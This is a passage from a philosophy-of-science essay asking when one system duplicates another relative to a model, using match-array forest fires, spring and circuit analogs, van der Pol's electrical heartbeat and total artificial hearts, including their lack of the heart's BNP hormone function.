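A margin can also be qualitative. Weisberg observes in *Validating Idealized Models* that the classic philosophical work on models is mostly about exact structural matches, whereas modellers often start by checking whether a model reproduces a broad pattern. For example, *Physical modelling of forest fire spreading through heterogeneous fuel beds* describes a model that calculates how heat from a fire front ignites randomly scattered fuel. The model showed the same critical behaviour as laboratory fires and as percolation theory, the mathematics of when random patches join up into a path, but its results differed quantitatively. It is therefore adequate if we only want the broad pattern, but may not be if we need accurate numbers.

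According to the College of Wooster, Harm Rotermund's group at Dalhousie University in Canada used an array of matches as a miniature forest in 2015, and their grid model of it gave satisfying results. Unlike a tree, though, a match ignites most easily at its head. Radiant heat can also ignite a match some distance away, whereas the rule lets fire spread only between neighbouring cells. Whether these differences matter depends on how closely we want the array to follow the rules.

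### Why Germany does not duplicate Portugal

Brinz also discusses an objection that leads to the absurd conclusion that Germany duplicates Portugal. Relative to the forest-fire model, a fire in northern Germany duplicates one in western Portugal, because the model ignores differences in railways, architecture and the height of the land. If we keep adding details that the model ignores, we eventually include the whole of both countries.

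Brinz replies that the model represents a fire and doesn't represent a country at all. A model of Portugal would have to let us draw conclusions about Portugal, even inaccurate ones, but the forest-fire model only lets us draw conclusions about a fire.

Two countries don't become duplicates because they contain similar fires, any more than two kitchens do because they contain similar cups of coffee. A critic could object that a conclusion about which Portuguese woods will burn is a conclusion about Portugal, but it covers only one process there. Weisberg similarly argues that a flat grid model of a beech forest doesn't get the forest's vertical structure wrong, because it isn't meant to represent it.

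The same restriction applies to devices that copy part of a brain. If a circuit duplicates a neuron relative to a model of its voltages, we can conclude that it has duplicated those voltage changes. To show that it had duplicated anything else about the neuron, we would need a model of more than voltages.

### A fact about the world or a choice of description?

The most serious objection is that Brinz makes duplication depend on a model, when people can copy things without modelling them. Brinz replies that nobody has to write the model down or even know about it. If a lazy student sets up the same matches just to play with them, the model still describes them correctly, so the matches still duplicate a forest fire. Simulations already depend on models, and we need some way of choosing the relevant details. Brinz also thinks duplication's dependence on a model explains how very different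 devices can all duplicate a heart.

But different models can produce different results for the same board. In *Using Match Stick Arrays to Analyze Forest Fire Propagation Along a Slope*, Ambrose and Manz measured how fast fire moved up and down tilted boards. An exponential curve fitted the speeds best when they kept the horizontal distance between match heads constant, a quadratic curve when they kept the vertical distance constant, and a straight line when they kept the distance along the slope constant.

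Richard Rothermel's 1972 model of wildfires, which Brinz mentions as an alternative to Drossel and Schwabl's, uses a different relationship between slope and speed, based on the square of the tangent of the slope's angle. The College of Wooster, where Ambrose and Manz worked, contrasts its results with Rothermel's. A tilted board might therefore duplicate a hillside fire relative to a simple grid model that ignores speed, but not relative to Rothermel's model.

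Each of these answers is still a fact that people can discover by burning matches. Similarly, a passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track, and neither is a matter of opinion. Weisberg finds a similar view among scientists who write about modelling. They think the choice of model depends on the interests of the scientific community, but they don't necessarily deny that the model's relationship to its target is objective. So there are still facts about duplication if it is relative to a model, but there is no further fact about whether the board is a duplicate independently of any model. Brinz accepts that there is no such further fact.

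Unfortunately, we can sometimes get the answer we want by choosing a suitable model. Clar and colleagues note that diseases, heart muscle and neurons also have a resting state, an excited state and a recovery period, much like the trees, fires and empty ground in their model. If someone's IVP specifies only that 2 means "excited", and the ITR specifies only that excited parts excite their neighbours, an epidemic would duplicate a forest fire.

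Brinz could object that "excited" doesn't refer to one measurable property, since it means a flame in one case and an infection in another. But "burning" covers different things too. A match head, unlike a spruce, contains its own oxygen, so a chemist could write a model of burning trees that excludes matches. The account has no rule for how general an interpretation may be, so the problem of grain also applies to the wording of the model.

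Choosing a model is rarely a problem for forest fires because people usually know what they want to find out, such as how far a fire will spread. It is harder for minds because people disagree about which features of a neuron a model has to include. A circuit might duplicate a neuron relative to a model that specifies only voltages and currents, but not relative to one that specifies ion channels. We can use Brinz's account to work out what follows from each model, but to choose between them we would need to know what neurons contribute to a mind.

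## Electrical analogs, and whether systems with the same equations are one kind of thing

Burning trees and burning matches share a model, and both involve fire. A weight on a spring and an electrical circuit have much less in common, but the same equation describes both, so each duplicates the other by the same-equations test.

### The spring and the circuit

Take a weight on a spring, and let x be its distance from where it rests. One prime means a rate of change and two primes mean the rate of change of that, so x′ is the weight's velocity and x″ is its acceleration. The spring pulls the weight back with a force of kx, where k is the spring's stiffness. A damper, such as a paddle in oil, resists the motion with a force of cx′. If the weight has mass m and an outside force F acts on it, Newton's second law gives:

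m x″ + c x′ + k x = F

Now take a loop of wire containing a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. Let q be the charge on the capacitor, so that q′ is the current. The voltages across the three components must add up to V, the voltage of any battery or other source in the loop:

L q″ + R q′ + q/C = V

The terms match one for one:

| Spring | Circuit |
|---|---|
| distance from rest, x | charge, q |
| velocity, x′ | current, q′ |
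| mass, m | inductance of the coil, L |
| damping, c | resistance, R |
| stiffness, k | 1/C, where C is the capacitance |
| outside force, F | source voltage, V |

The matching parts also do similar jobs. A coil keeps a current flowing much as a heavy weight keeps moving, and a charged capacitor drives charge back round the loop much as a stretched spring pulls the weight back. The damper and the resistor both turn energy into heat.

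Suppose the weight is 1 kg, the stiffness is 100 newtons per metre and the damping is 2 newton-seconds per metre. The circuit has a 1-henry coil, a 2-ohm resistor and a 0.01-farad capacitor, and nothing drives either system from outside. Ginoux and Letellier (2014), in *Van der Pol and the history of relaxation oscillations*, quote a formula for the period that the British engineer William Duddell used when he was experimenting with arc lamps:

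T = 2π / √(1/(LC) − R²/(4L²))

For this circuit, T is 2π/√(100 − 1), or 0.63 seconds, so the charge oscillates at about 10 radians per second. Each swing is about 53% as large as the one before, a ratio of e^(−RT/2L). Replacing the circuit's symbols with the spring's gives the same two values. A weight that we pull 10 cm from its rest position and release comes back to 5.3 cm after one cycle, 2.8 cm after two and 1.5 cm after three. A capacitor that starts with 0.1 coulombs has 0.053, 0.028 and 0.015 coulombs after the same numbers of cycles.

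The circuit fails the same-quantities test because charge isn't distance and current isn't velocity. But the two systems share one physical quantity, energy. The stretched spring and the charged capacitor both start with half a joule, and each system turns 0.36 joules into heat during the first cycle. A model that tracked only energy would describe both in the same units, and the circuit would pass the test relative to that model. So the result of the test depends on which quantities the model includes, even for a system as simple as a spring.

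### The scale model

Engineers who test a model car in a wind tunnel don't need to translate one quantity into another. Suppose they want to know the drag on a car at 20 metres per second, and they build a quarter-scale model. Air flows around both in the same pattern if they have the same Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by the air's kinematic viscosity (roughly, its stickiness relative to its density). The model is a quarter as long, so in ordinary air the wind has to blow at 80 metres per second.

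The drag on the model then equals the drag on the car, because air at four times the speed pushes sixteen times as hard on each square centimetre, and the model has a sixteenth of the area.

The wind tunnel has real air speeds, pressures and forces, so it passes the same-quantities test as well as the same-equations test. It also has the same inner process, since air pushes past a solid surface in both cases. In a footnote to *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, Brinz suggests that physical models might be better understood as duplicates of their targets. That seems right for the model car if the target is the airflow, but it wouldn't be right if the target were the car as a means of transport.

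### An electrical heartbeat

A heart keeps itself beating. *Self-oscillation* (2011) quotes the physician Galen, who noted in the second century that a heart removed from the chest keeps moving for a considerable time. The spring and the circuit can't reproduce this because their oscillations die away unless something outside drives them.

A relaxation oscillator builds up slowly to a threshold, discharges suddenly and starts again. In one simple version, a battery charges a capacitor through a resistor until the voltage is high enough for a neon lamp to conduct. The lamp then flashes and drains the capacitor, and the charging begins again. With a 120-volt battery, a 1-megohm resistor and a 1-microfarad capacitor, a lamp that fires at 80 volts flashes about every 1.1 seconds, assuming each flash empties the capacitor completely. Doubling the resistance doubles the time between flashes. The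 name comes from "relaxation time", an engineer's term for how long a capacitor takes to charge or discharge.

In 1926 Balthazar van der Pol, a Dutch physicist at the Philips research laboratory, published an equation whose solutions include the sudden switching:

v″ − ε(1 − v²)v′ + v = 0

This is like the spring equation with a mass and stiffness of 1, except that the damping depends on v. When v is between −1 and 1, the damping is negative and adds energy; outside that range, it removes energy. Mary Cartwright, a mathematician who worked on the equation for years, explains in *Balthazar van der Pol*, her obituary of him, that there is exactly one stable rhythm and that every starting state except complete rest leads to it. No linear equation, such as the one for the spring, behaves like this.

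When ε is small, v rises and falls smoothly with a period of about 6.3. When ε is large, v falls slowly from 2 to 1, drops suddenly to −2, rises slowly to −1 and jumps back to 2. At ε = 10, a cycle takes about 20 units of time. Van der Pol first gave the period as about 10, a mistake that Ginoux and Letellier say is obvious from his own graph.

Others had already noticed that very different devices could share an equation of this sort. In 1919 the French engineer Paul Janet pointed out "unexpected analogies" between a humming arc lamp, a radio valve and an electric motor that kept reversing direction despite a steady supply. He found one equation for all three. Van der Pol then removed the units, so v no longer had to be a current or a voltage. Ginoux and Letellier regard this as his real breakthrough because it shifted the focus from the physical process to the dynamics.

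Van der Pol used this freedom to class a wide range of phenomena as relaxation oscillations, including squeaking doors, flags in the wind, shivering, epidemics, economic crises, flowers that close at night and the beating of the heart.

In 1928 Balthazar van der Pol and his colleague Johannes van der Mark published an electrical model of the heart. It had three relaxation oscillators, one for the sinus (the heart's natural pacemaker), one for the upper chambers and one for the lower chambers. Another component delayed the signal to the lower chambers, as the tissue between the chambers does in a real heart. According to *Self-oscillation*, the model reproduced many features of electrocardiograms, the voltage traces recorded from the skin, of both healthy and diseased hearts. Exploratorium's *Balthazar van der Pol (1889-1959)* adds that van der Pol built several such circuits, hoping to learn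 how to steady an irregular heartbeat.

Later versions show more clearly how an electrical fault can correspond to a medical one. *Slow invariant manifold of heartbeat model* (2014) describes a circuit with two oscillators, one for the natural pacemaker and one for the node that passes the beat on to the lower chambers. A 0.11-ohm resistance couples them, and changing only that resistance can produce Wenckebach block, an arrhythmia in which each beat takes longer to get through than the last, until one doesn't get through. *Generation of ECG signals from a reaction-diffusion model spatially discretized* and *ECG Patient Simulator Based on Mathematical Models* return to three oscillators. The patient simulator covers a normal rhythm, a slow one, ventricular flutter and ventricular fibrillation, in which the lower chambers quiver instead of pumping properly.

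### How much of a heart the circuit duplicates

Van der Pol's circuit beats like a heart and moves no blood. It therefore lacks the outward power that most people care about in a heart. (A circuit can make a real heart beat if we wire it to one, as pacemakers do, but then the heart does the pumping.)

Van der Pol's circuit, unlike the one that matched the spring, shares a quantity with its target. The heart's pacemaker cells have a voltage that builds up and switches, and so does the circuit. If we only care about that voltage, the circuit passes the same-quantities test. But the process that produces the voltage is different. In the heart, the slow build-up depends partly on a flow of positively charged ions into the cell, which physiologists call the "funny current". Adrenaline is believed to speed up the heart by increasing this flow, and the drug ivabradine slows the heart by suppressing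 it. Neither substance would speed up or slow down van der Pol's oscillators in this way.

A heart may not even obey van der Pol's equation. Żebrowski, Grudziński and colleagues (2007), in *Nonlinear oscillator model reproducing various phenomena*, explain why relaxation oscillators are good models of the heart. When a faster signal drives a relaxation oscillator, it adjusts its rate without changing its amplitude, so the fastest pacemaker in the heart sets the pace for the rest.

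But they also list what the plain equation gets wrong. Its waves are always symmetrical about zero, unlike a heart cell's. Increasing the damping also lengthens both the time when a cell can't fire again and the time when it is slowly building up to its next beat. A model of the heart should be able to change these separately. Żebrowski and colleagues therefore altered the equation. In their version, a single well-timed pulse can make the oscillator pause, much as a real heart can pause after one stray early beat.

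By the same-equations test, van der Pol's circuit duplicates the heart's rhythm only when both are described coarsely, because in finer detail the circuit and the heart follow different equations.

### Why shared equations might make a kind

The same-equations test would look much more reasonable if everything that obeys a given equation belonged to one natural kind. A circuit that duplicated a spring would then belong to the same kind as the spring, and we could expect much of what we learned about one to hold for the other. Scientists do reason from one oscillator to another in this way.

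Van der Pol discovered entrainment, the locking of one rhythm onto another, in relaxation oscillators he had built from electrical parts. *Self-oscillation* says that the same effect explains how the heart's pacemaker cells stay synchronized and how thousands of fireflies flash at once. *Spatial Noise in Coupling Strength and Natural Frequency within a Pacemaker Network* says that physiologists began using coupled oscillators in 1961 to explain slow electrical waves in the small intestine. About ten years later, a chain of related oscillators reproduced the intestine's "frequency plateaus", stretches along which neighbouring sections keep the same rate.

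The philosopher Benjamin Jantzen has proposed a definition of "kind" that fits these cases. It is based on dynamical symmetry, which is roughly a change that leads to the same final state whether we make it before or after letting the system run. For example, if we pull the weight to 10 cm and wait one cycle, it is at 5.3 cm, and doubling that gives 10.6 cm. If we double the distance first, to 20 cm, and then wait one cycle, we also get 10.6 cm. Doubling the charge in the circuit works the same way.

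For van der Pol's oscillator, the order of doubling and waiting matters. Suppose v is at its usual peak of 2. If we wait several cycles and then double v, it is 4. If we double v first and then wait, the oscillator settles back to its usual peak of 2.

*Dynamical Kinds and their Discovery* (2016) defines a dynamical kind as a class of systems that share a set of these symmetries, including how the symmetries combine. For example, doubling and then tripling is the same as multiplying by six. We need the whole set because a single symmetry can be very common. Doubling also works for the cooling coffee, if we double how many degrees it is above room temperature.

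This is a better proposal than grouping things by their equations, because we can test it by intervening on a system before anyone knows its equation. It also groups the spring with the circuit and separates both from the heart model, which is what an engineer would want. The grouping doesn't depend on what any of them is made of.

*What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* explains a related idea from Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, who ask why a drastically simplified model can explain how a fluid flows. The model is a grid of points, far fewer than the particles in the fluid, and the points don't behave much like molecules. Batterman and Rice answer that the model and the fluid are in the same universality class, a set of systems that show the same large-scale behaviour whatever their small-scale details. A system will flow if its nearby parts affect each other, certain quantities are conserved,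 and its arrangement has the right symmetry. The model meets all three conditions, so on this view it is itself an instance of the behaviour it explains.

That sounds a lot like duplication, but it can lead to odd results. Some oil droplets can move along a chemical gradient, as bacteria do when they look for food. The philosopher Patrick McGivern noticed that, on Batterman and Rice's view, either these droplets are cognitive themselves or they are useless as minimal models of cognition.

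*What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* rejects both options. It argues that cognitive behaviours don't form a universality class. A bacterium senses chemicals and steers to meet its own needs, and the droplet shows no sign of doing so. The droplet is still useful because it shows that this sort of movement doesn't always require the internal machinery that people had assumed. We can therefore learn about one system from another of a different kind, as when an engineer uses a circuit to work out how fast a spring will bounce.

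### Formal and material analogies

In the 1960s Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, distinguished two kinds of analogy. Two systems have a formal analogy if they are different interpretations of the same mathematics, like the spring and the circuit. They have a material analogy if they resemble each other in properties we can recognize without a theory, as an echo and a mirror reflection do.

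Hesse thought that scientists need material analogies to make predictions about something they don't yet understand. We can match the spring with the circuit, term by term, only once we have both equations. But someone who had never heard of the Reynolds number could still guess that wind would push on a real car if it pushed on a model of one.

Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, used a similar distinction in 2002 to separate experiments from simulations. He argued that in an experiment, the system in the laboratory has "the same 'material' causes" as the target, as Brinz quotes him. A simulation only has to match the target's form. This explains why people tend to trust a wind tunnel more than a calculation. The tunnel uses real air, which behaves the same way even if engineers have the equations slightly wrong.

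Wendy Parker, a philosopher who writes about climate and weather models, replied in 2009 that similarity in the *relevant* respects is what matters. Building one system from the same material as the other is sometimes a good way to achieve this, but not always the best. A forecaster would learn more about tomorrow's weather from a good computer model than from a laboratory tank of real air and water vapour.

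The model car illustrates Parker's point. If the engineers run the tunnel at the car's speed of 20 metres per second, they have the right material but only a quarter of the right Reynolds number. They would do better to put the model in water. Water's kinematic viscosity is roughly a fifteenth of air's, so a flow of about 5 metres per second would give the right Reynolds number, and therefore the right flow pattern, even though the car itself moves through air.

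Parker shows in reply that Guala's rule is a poor guide to which method gives the best evidence. But giving good evidence about a process is different from duplicating it, and the forecaster's tank is the only one of the methods that could produce rain.

Richard Boyd, an American philosopher of science, gave an influential account of natural kinds that helps to explain what a shared equation leaves out. On his account, the members of a kind have a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because an underlying mechanism keeps them together. If you know that a spring is steel, you can infer that it conducts electricity, rusts in the rain and sticks to a magnet, because all of these depend on what steel is. If you know only that something is a damped oscillator with a natural frequency of 10 radians per second, you can work out how it will respond to being pushed at other frequencies,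 but you can't infer whether it will rust.

Likewise, a circuit that reproduces the heart's rhythm can help someone predict what weaker coupling will do, but not how a patient will react to ivabradine.

A supporter of the same-equations test could reply that Boyd let kinds vary with the discipline that uses them. "Damped oscillator" might then be a good kind for someone who studies vibration, even if it is useless to a metallurgist. That seems fair, but it means the circuit and the spring are one kind only for purposes that don't depend on what they are made of. Part of the disagreement is over whether a neuron's material matters.

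Because van der Pol's list relied on a similar pattern, some items on it had roughly similar graphs but didn't share an equation. Ginoux and Letellier point out that he never clearly defined relaxation oscillations mathematically. "Slow change, then a sudden jump" is vague enough to fit many things, and researchers soon began finding examples everywhere. The French physicist Yves Rocard complained of a "very extended generalization" of the concept. Ginoux and Letellier think that one of van der Pol's own examples, the daily movement of a plant's leaves, clearly doesn't belong.

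### Overloading the spring and the circuit

So many things obey the spring's equation because almost any stable thing with some inertia will follow an equation like it when nudged slightly. *Self-oscillation* gives a version for any number of connected parts, with "generalized inertias" in place of masses, and says that it is usually a good approximation for small disturbances from equilibrium. The fact that two systems share the equation therefore tells us little about them beyond how they respond to small disturbances.

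Larger disturbances reveal the differences. The spring pulls with 10 newtons at 10 cm, and the capacitor is at 10 volts when it holds 0.1 coulombs. Suppose the spring can take 30 newtons without permanent damage and the capacitor can take 30 volts. We pull the weight to 50 cm and try to put 0.5 coulombs on the capacitor. According to the equation, one cycle later the weight would be at about 27 cm and the capacitor would hold about 0.27 coulombs.

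Neither system reaches that point. The steel yields, meaning it stretches permanently. When we let go, the weight bounces around a new resting position a little lower than the old one, at nearly the same rate as before. In the capacitor, the insulating layer breaks down and lets current through. If the capacitor fails as a short circuit, the term q/C disappears from the equation, and the circuit doesn't oscillate because only a coil and a resistor are left.

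Nobody could have predicted what happened to the capacitor by watching the spring. We would need to know about metals for the spring and insulators for the capacitor. This is also a problem for the doubling test, because we can double the distance forever on paper but only a few times with a real spring. *Dynamical Kinds and their Discovery* notes that some transformations on paper may not match anything we could actually do to a system, and might then not count as symmetries.

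The model car does better under the same treatment. As the wind speed approaches the speed of sound, the air begins to compress, and the simple equations for slow airflow stop working. They would fail for a full-sized car at that speed for the same reason, so the tunnel is still a useful guide there. It can't show everything about the real car, though, since a clay model won't crumple like a steel car.

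Overloading shows that the spring and the circuit aren't one kind in the way that two pieces of gold are. Every equation has a limited range, and two steel springs can also yield at different loads without anyone concluding that they are different kinds of thing. But both springs yield in the way that steel does, and tests on one help us estimate when the other will yield. Overloading is weaker evidence that the circuit fails to duplicate the spring's *oscillation*. If we have said in advance that we only care about swings of up to 30 cm, what happens at 50 cm is irrelevant. The two systems may still be duplicates in some narrower respect.

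It also raises the question of how far outside normal conditions a device proposed as a duplicate must match the original. An equation for a neuron's ordinary behaviour, for example, may not cover what happens when the neuron runs short of oxygen or is exposed to an unfamiliar drug.

### Obeying an equation and calculating with it

The charge in the circuit follows the same equation as the spring, but a laptop can calculate the solution without having any quantity that follows it. Brinz explains the difference in terms of how computers store numbers.

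A common format uses 32 memory cells for each number. One cell stores the sign, eight store the power of two, and the other 23 store the remaining digits. Suppose each cell is a capacitor that stands for a 1 when charged. Storing the number 1 then takes seven charged capacitors, and storing 2 takes only one. So when the calculated distance doubles from 1 metre to 2, most of the charge in those cells disappears. When it doubles again, to 4 metres, the number of charged capacitors rises to two. Nothing physical in those cells grows and shrinks in step with the distance.

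Someone might object that "storing the number 2" is a real property of the 32 capacitors together, just as temperature is a real property of many molecules together but not of any single one. Brinz replies that hot things are hotter than cold things whatever scale we use, whereas the order of the stored numbers depends on a coding convention. Under another convention, the pattern that now stands for 2 could stand for a smaller number than the pattern that now stands for 1.

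This is a good reason to say that the laptop doesn't obey the equation. But it doesn't affect Chalmers's point about patterns of cause and effect, because building a different coding convention into the hardware would leave the pattern unchanged.

A system can obey an equation and also be used to calculate its solutions. Before digital computers took over, engineers often solved an equation by building something that obeyed it and taking measurements. *Analogue mathematical instruments* describes a group of French physicists and engineers who designed such instruments between 1948 and 1964 to find and display approximate solutions. We could use our coil, resistor and capacitor in the same way to predict how a spring will move. That use would make the circuit a calculating device, but its charge would still obey the equation. So the fact that an analog silicon neuron was built as a computing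 device is no objection to it.

A digital computer can also get round the rule quite easily. Suppose we connect the laptop to a converter that puts out one volt for every metre of calculated distance. The output is a real voltage that rises and falls exactly as the spring's equation requires, so the same-equations test, as worded, does not exclude it. The voltage follows the equation only because a program sets it, much as the hotplate cooled the pan at the right rate only because a controller adjusted it.

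### What the same-equations test lets in

Under the same-equations test, the circuit duplicates the spring and, at a coarse level of description, van der Pol's circuit duplicates a heart's rhythm. The test excludes most digital calculations, but not reliably, since a laptop's forest fire calculation could pass, and so could a laptop with a converter attached.

The test could justify some of these results. If the target is only a pattern of change, such as an oscillation that shrinks by 47% each cycle, the circuit has that pattern and the laptop's memory cells don't. The mistake is to conclude that a system with the same pattern is the same kind of thing, for example that a circuit is a heart because it matches a heart's rhythm.

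The test can also be too strict. A spring that has yielded no longer obeys its old equation while it is stretching, but it is still a spring. Likewise, if we chose the equation for the heart's rhythm, a mechanical pump with no natural pacemaker would not count as duplicating a heart, even if it was keeping somebody alive.

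## Artificial hearts

Searle's example of a successful duplicate is the artificial heart. In a 2014 article in The New York Review of Books, quoted in *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), he writes that computer models helped engineers build artificial hearts, but that a model isn't a working mechanism. The artificial heart "has to duplicate the causal powers of real hearts to pump blood". Engineers found they could do this without muscle tissue, so he thinks it may be possible to make an artificial brain out of different materials too.

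Searle introduces this example by contrasting a model with "a duplication of the causal mechanisms". But a heart moves blood by contracting its muscle, and an artificial heart has no muscle, so it moves blood by a different process. If it still counts as a successful duplication, Searle must require only the same effect, as he did with the petrol and diesel engines.

Ned O'Gorman, who teaches communication at the University of Illinois, objected in The Hedgehog Review (2014) that an artificial heart duplicates a real one in only one respect. He asked whether it can skip a beat in terror, grow stronger with exercise or weaker on a poor diet, or be eaten and digested, since these are also causal powers of hearts. He prefers a continuum that runs from concepts through models to duplications.

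He is right that the duplication is partial, but Searle did specify that he meant pumping. The continuum also makes models look closer to duplicates than they are. Adding detail to a computer model of a heart may improve its predictions, but it doesn't bring the model any closer to pumping blood.

### Pumps that beat and pumps that spin

At rest, each side of the heart pumps about 70 millilitres of blood about 72 times a minute, or roughly 5 litres a minute. The right side supplies the lungs and the left side supplies the rest of the body, and a total artificial heart has to do both.

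*With “Real Momentum,” Total Artificial Heart Technology Faces Defining Chapter* (Bagley, 2026) describes the first attempt to implant an artificial heart in a human, by the Houston surgeon Denton Cooley in 1969. A bedside console sent compressed air through hoses to inflate and deflate balloons inside two pumps in the patient's chest. Blood flow was excellent at first, but the pumps destroyed red blood cells so quickly that the patient's kidneys failed. After 64 hours the surgeons replaced the device with a donor heart, and the patient died 32 hours later.

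Searle's phrase, the heart's power to pump blood, can mean just moving blood at the right rate, or it can mean moving blood without damaging it. Cooley's device duplicated the power in the first sense but not in the second.

The Jarvik-7 of the 1980s and its descendant, the SynCardia heart, also run on compressed air. The air pushes a flexible membrane, which squeezes blood out of a chamber through a one-way valve. When the air leaves, the chamber refills through another valve. At 70 millilitres a beat and 100 beats a minute, such a pump moves 7 litres a minute. Its membrane flexes 144,000 times a day, more than 50 million times a year, and Bagley reports that this workload eventually wears out membranes and valves. Aeson, a heart made by the French company Carmat, also pulses, but motors inside it push fluid against the membranes.

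BiVACOR, a newer titanium heart, has no valves or squeezing chambers. Its one moving part is a spinning disc with vanes on both faces, one set pumping blood to the lungs and the other to the body. Magnets hold the disc in place so that it touches nothing. The maker's *A heart being developed to outlast the body* gives the device's capacity as more than 20 litres a minute, about four times what a resting adult needs.

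A pump spinning at a constant speed produces little or no pulse. A blood pressure of 120 over 80 swings between those two figures with every beat and averages about 93. A rotor might hold the pressure near 93. Its pressure would then match the heart's when averaged over each minute, but differ by as much as 27 points in readings taken ten times a second. BiVACOR can reduce the difference by changing the disc's speed once a second, which creates a pulse that doctors can feel and ordinary blood-pressure cuffs can detect.

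The rotor also meets part of O'Gorman's challenge. According to Bagley, BiVACOR patients' blood flow increased when they exerted themselves, without anyone adjusting the pump. In earlier animal experiments with spinning pumps, higher blood pressure at the inlet increased flow even at a constant speed. A natural heart responds similarly but through a different process. When more blood returns to it, the extra blood stretches the muscle, and stretched muscle contracts harder. The rotor does not reproduce the heart's response in O'Gorman's moment of terror, because nerves and adrenaline speed up a frightened person's heart, while adrenaline has no effect on the rotor's titanium disc.

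*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* counts total artificial hearts as duplicates relative to fluid-dynamical models, but whether they are duplicates depends on which model we use. If the model contains only the pressure and flow in the main arteries, averaged over a minute, the SynCardia and BiVACOR hearts can both fit it. If it includes chambers that fill and empty through valves, the SynCardia heart fits and the BiVACOR heart doesn't. Neither fits a model that explains the flow by the contraction of muscle fibres.

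### How long patients have lived with them

Nearly 2,000 people have received the SynCardia heart or an earlier version of it, according to Bagley. In a ten-year study, 79% of patients with the device survived until they could have a transplant, compared with 46% of a control group. Patients typically depend on it for months, and infection and stroke are still serious risks.

CARMAT's *EFICAS Study Results Confirm the Clinical Performance of the Aeson* (2026) reports that 40 of 55 patients (72.7%) met the trial's main goal, compared with a historical benchmark of 38%. An earlier CARMAT statement defines that goal as surviving six months without a disabling stroke, or having a successful transplant within that time. These figures can't show whether Aeson is better or worse than SynCardia, because the two studies defined success differently. In a smaller analysis, CARMAT's *Publication in the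 JACC* gives a six-month survival rate of 90% for ten patients who had been in cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood to the organs. By December 2026, 122 patients had received the Carmat heart, according to RTL's *122 patients ont été implantés* (2026).

BiVACOR reports that all five patients in its first American study, who received their devices between July and November 2024, went on to have a transplant. The first patient needed the device for only eight days. These results are encouraging, but the sample is very small. If each patient had only a 60% chance of reaching a transplant, all five would still do so about 8% of the time.

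In Australia, a man in his forties became the first BiVACOR patient to leave hospital with the device. He lived with it for 105 days before his transplant in March 2025, according to Monash University's *Australia’s first durable total artificial heart implant announced as a success* (2025). Two later Australian patients died of bleeding inside the skull several weeks after their operations. Bagley writes that an independent review pointed to the management of the patients' blood pressure and anticoagulant drugs rather than to the device.

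Patients with artificial hearts need anti-clotting drugs even if the pump works perfectly, because blood tends to clot on artificial surfaces. The lining of a healthy heart doesn't cause this problem. So if the description of pumping includes "without making the blood clot", today's devices meet it only with the help of a drug.

None of these studies compares an artificial heart with a healthy one, and some, such as BiVACOR's first, have no comparison group. BiVACOR says it is designing for more than 20 years of use, but use in patients has so far shown only that its pump can do a heart's work for months.

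### The heart is also a gland

A heart also releases hormones, which none of these pumps can do. These hormones, called natriuretic peptides, make the kidneys get rid of salt and water. *Heart Failure*, a review of blood tests for the condition, says that two of them, ANP and BNP, are cardiac hormones in every respect, and that the heart therefore has an endocrine function.

Shah (2020), in *Renal function after implantation of the total artificial heart*, explains that the muscle cells of the heart's lower chambers release BNP when too much fluid stretches them. BNP widens the arteries and suppresses hormones that make the body hold on to salt and water. Surgeons remove both lower chambers when they put in an artificial heart, so this supply of BNP suddenly stops.

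Kidney failure is very common after the operation. Shah cites reports in which 19% to 62% of patients needed dialysis. In one registry, 29% of patients who had not been on dialysis before the operation needed it after. At Shah's own hospital, kidney failure was associated with a sixfold increase in deaths among people on the device.

There is some evidence that the missing hormone, BNP, is to blame. In *Role of B-Type Natriuretic Peptide and Effect of Nesiritide*, Delgado, Wadia and colleagues (2005) studied patients with an earlier artificial heart, the AbioCor. They write that the sudden loss of BNP impairs the kidneys even when blood pressure and flow are normal, which suggests that good pumping isn't enough. Shah reports that urine output rose in their three patients after doctors gave them nesiritide, a synthetic form of BNP. Shah's group then gave nesiritide to five patients whose kidneys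 were failing after the operation, and their urine output increased three- or fourfold.

Spiliopoulos, Serrano and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of recombinant-BNP-infusions on renal function following total artificial heart-implantation*, reviewed 22 past operations. The 11 patients who had received BNP needed dialysis less often and produced more urine than the other 11. But patients were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

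Nearly two-thirds of patients at Shah's hospital needed dialysis even though doctors routinely gave nesiritide, which suggests that losing BNP isn't the only cause of kidney failure. Many people who receive an artificial heart are already close to death, and their kidneys have gone without enough blood for some time. A proper comparison might have separated the two causes, but the trial recorded in Virginia Commonwealth University's *Nesiritide and Renal Function After the Total Artificial Heart* began in 2013 and stopped in 2014 because too few patients enrolled. The manufacturer later stopped making nesiritide. Losing BNP probably harms the kidneys, but nobody knows how much of the kidney failure it causes.

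Patients with an assist pump keep their own heart, and the pump helps one side of it. *Biomarkers in Patients with Left Ventricular Assist Device* reports that their levels of natriuretic hormones fall too. But in animals with such pumps, the heart still released ANP when pressure in the veins rose. So a heart with an assist pump has less need to secrete the hormone but can still do so, unlike an artificial heart.

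Delgado and colleagues also found that patients' BNP levels eventually returned to normal, and inferred that other tissues must produce some BNP. The patient's body may therefore recover an ability that the device still lacks, so we can't credit the device with the recovery.

### How the verdict changes

The same working artificial heart is a duplicate if pumping is the only power it has to reproduce, but not if it also has to control the body's salt and water, which it doesn't do.

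We could try to rescue the second verdict by counting the artificial heart and a drip of nesiritide as one system. At a coarse level of detail that might be enough, since the drip puts BNP back in the blood. But a natural heart releases more of the hormone when fluid stretches it and less when the fluid has gone, while a steady drip always supplies the same amount. To reproduce the power at this finer level, the system would need a sensor and a pump that adjusted the dose. It would then match the heart's effect on the kidneys more closely, although it would still contain no heart cells.

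It isn't obvious how long the list should be. O'Gorman's example of being eaten would belong on it only if the list were for a cannibal or a pathologist. The hormones are harder to leave out because the patient's life may depend on them.

Brinz compares the titanium heart with hearts that researchers have printed from human tissue. A printed heart has the right type of cells and roughly the right anatomy, but it can't do a heart's job in a patient. Brinz argues that it duplicates a heart relative to anatomical and immunological models, while the titanium heart does so relative to models of fluid flow. An immunologist might use the printed heart to learn how a patient's body would respond to the tissue, but couldn't learn this from the titanium heart.

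Two things can therefore each duplicate a heart without duplicating each other in any respect that matters. The metal heart pumps without any living cells, while the printed heart has living cells but doesn't pump. A surgeon learns almost nothing from the statement "this is a duplicate heart" unless the speaker also specifies which model they are using.

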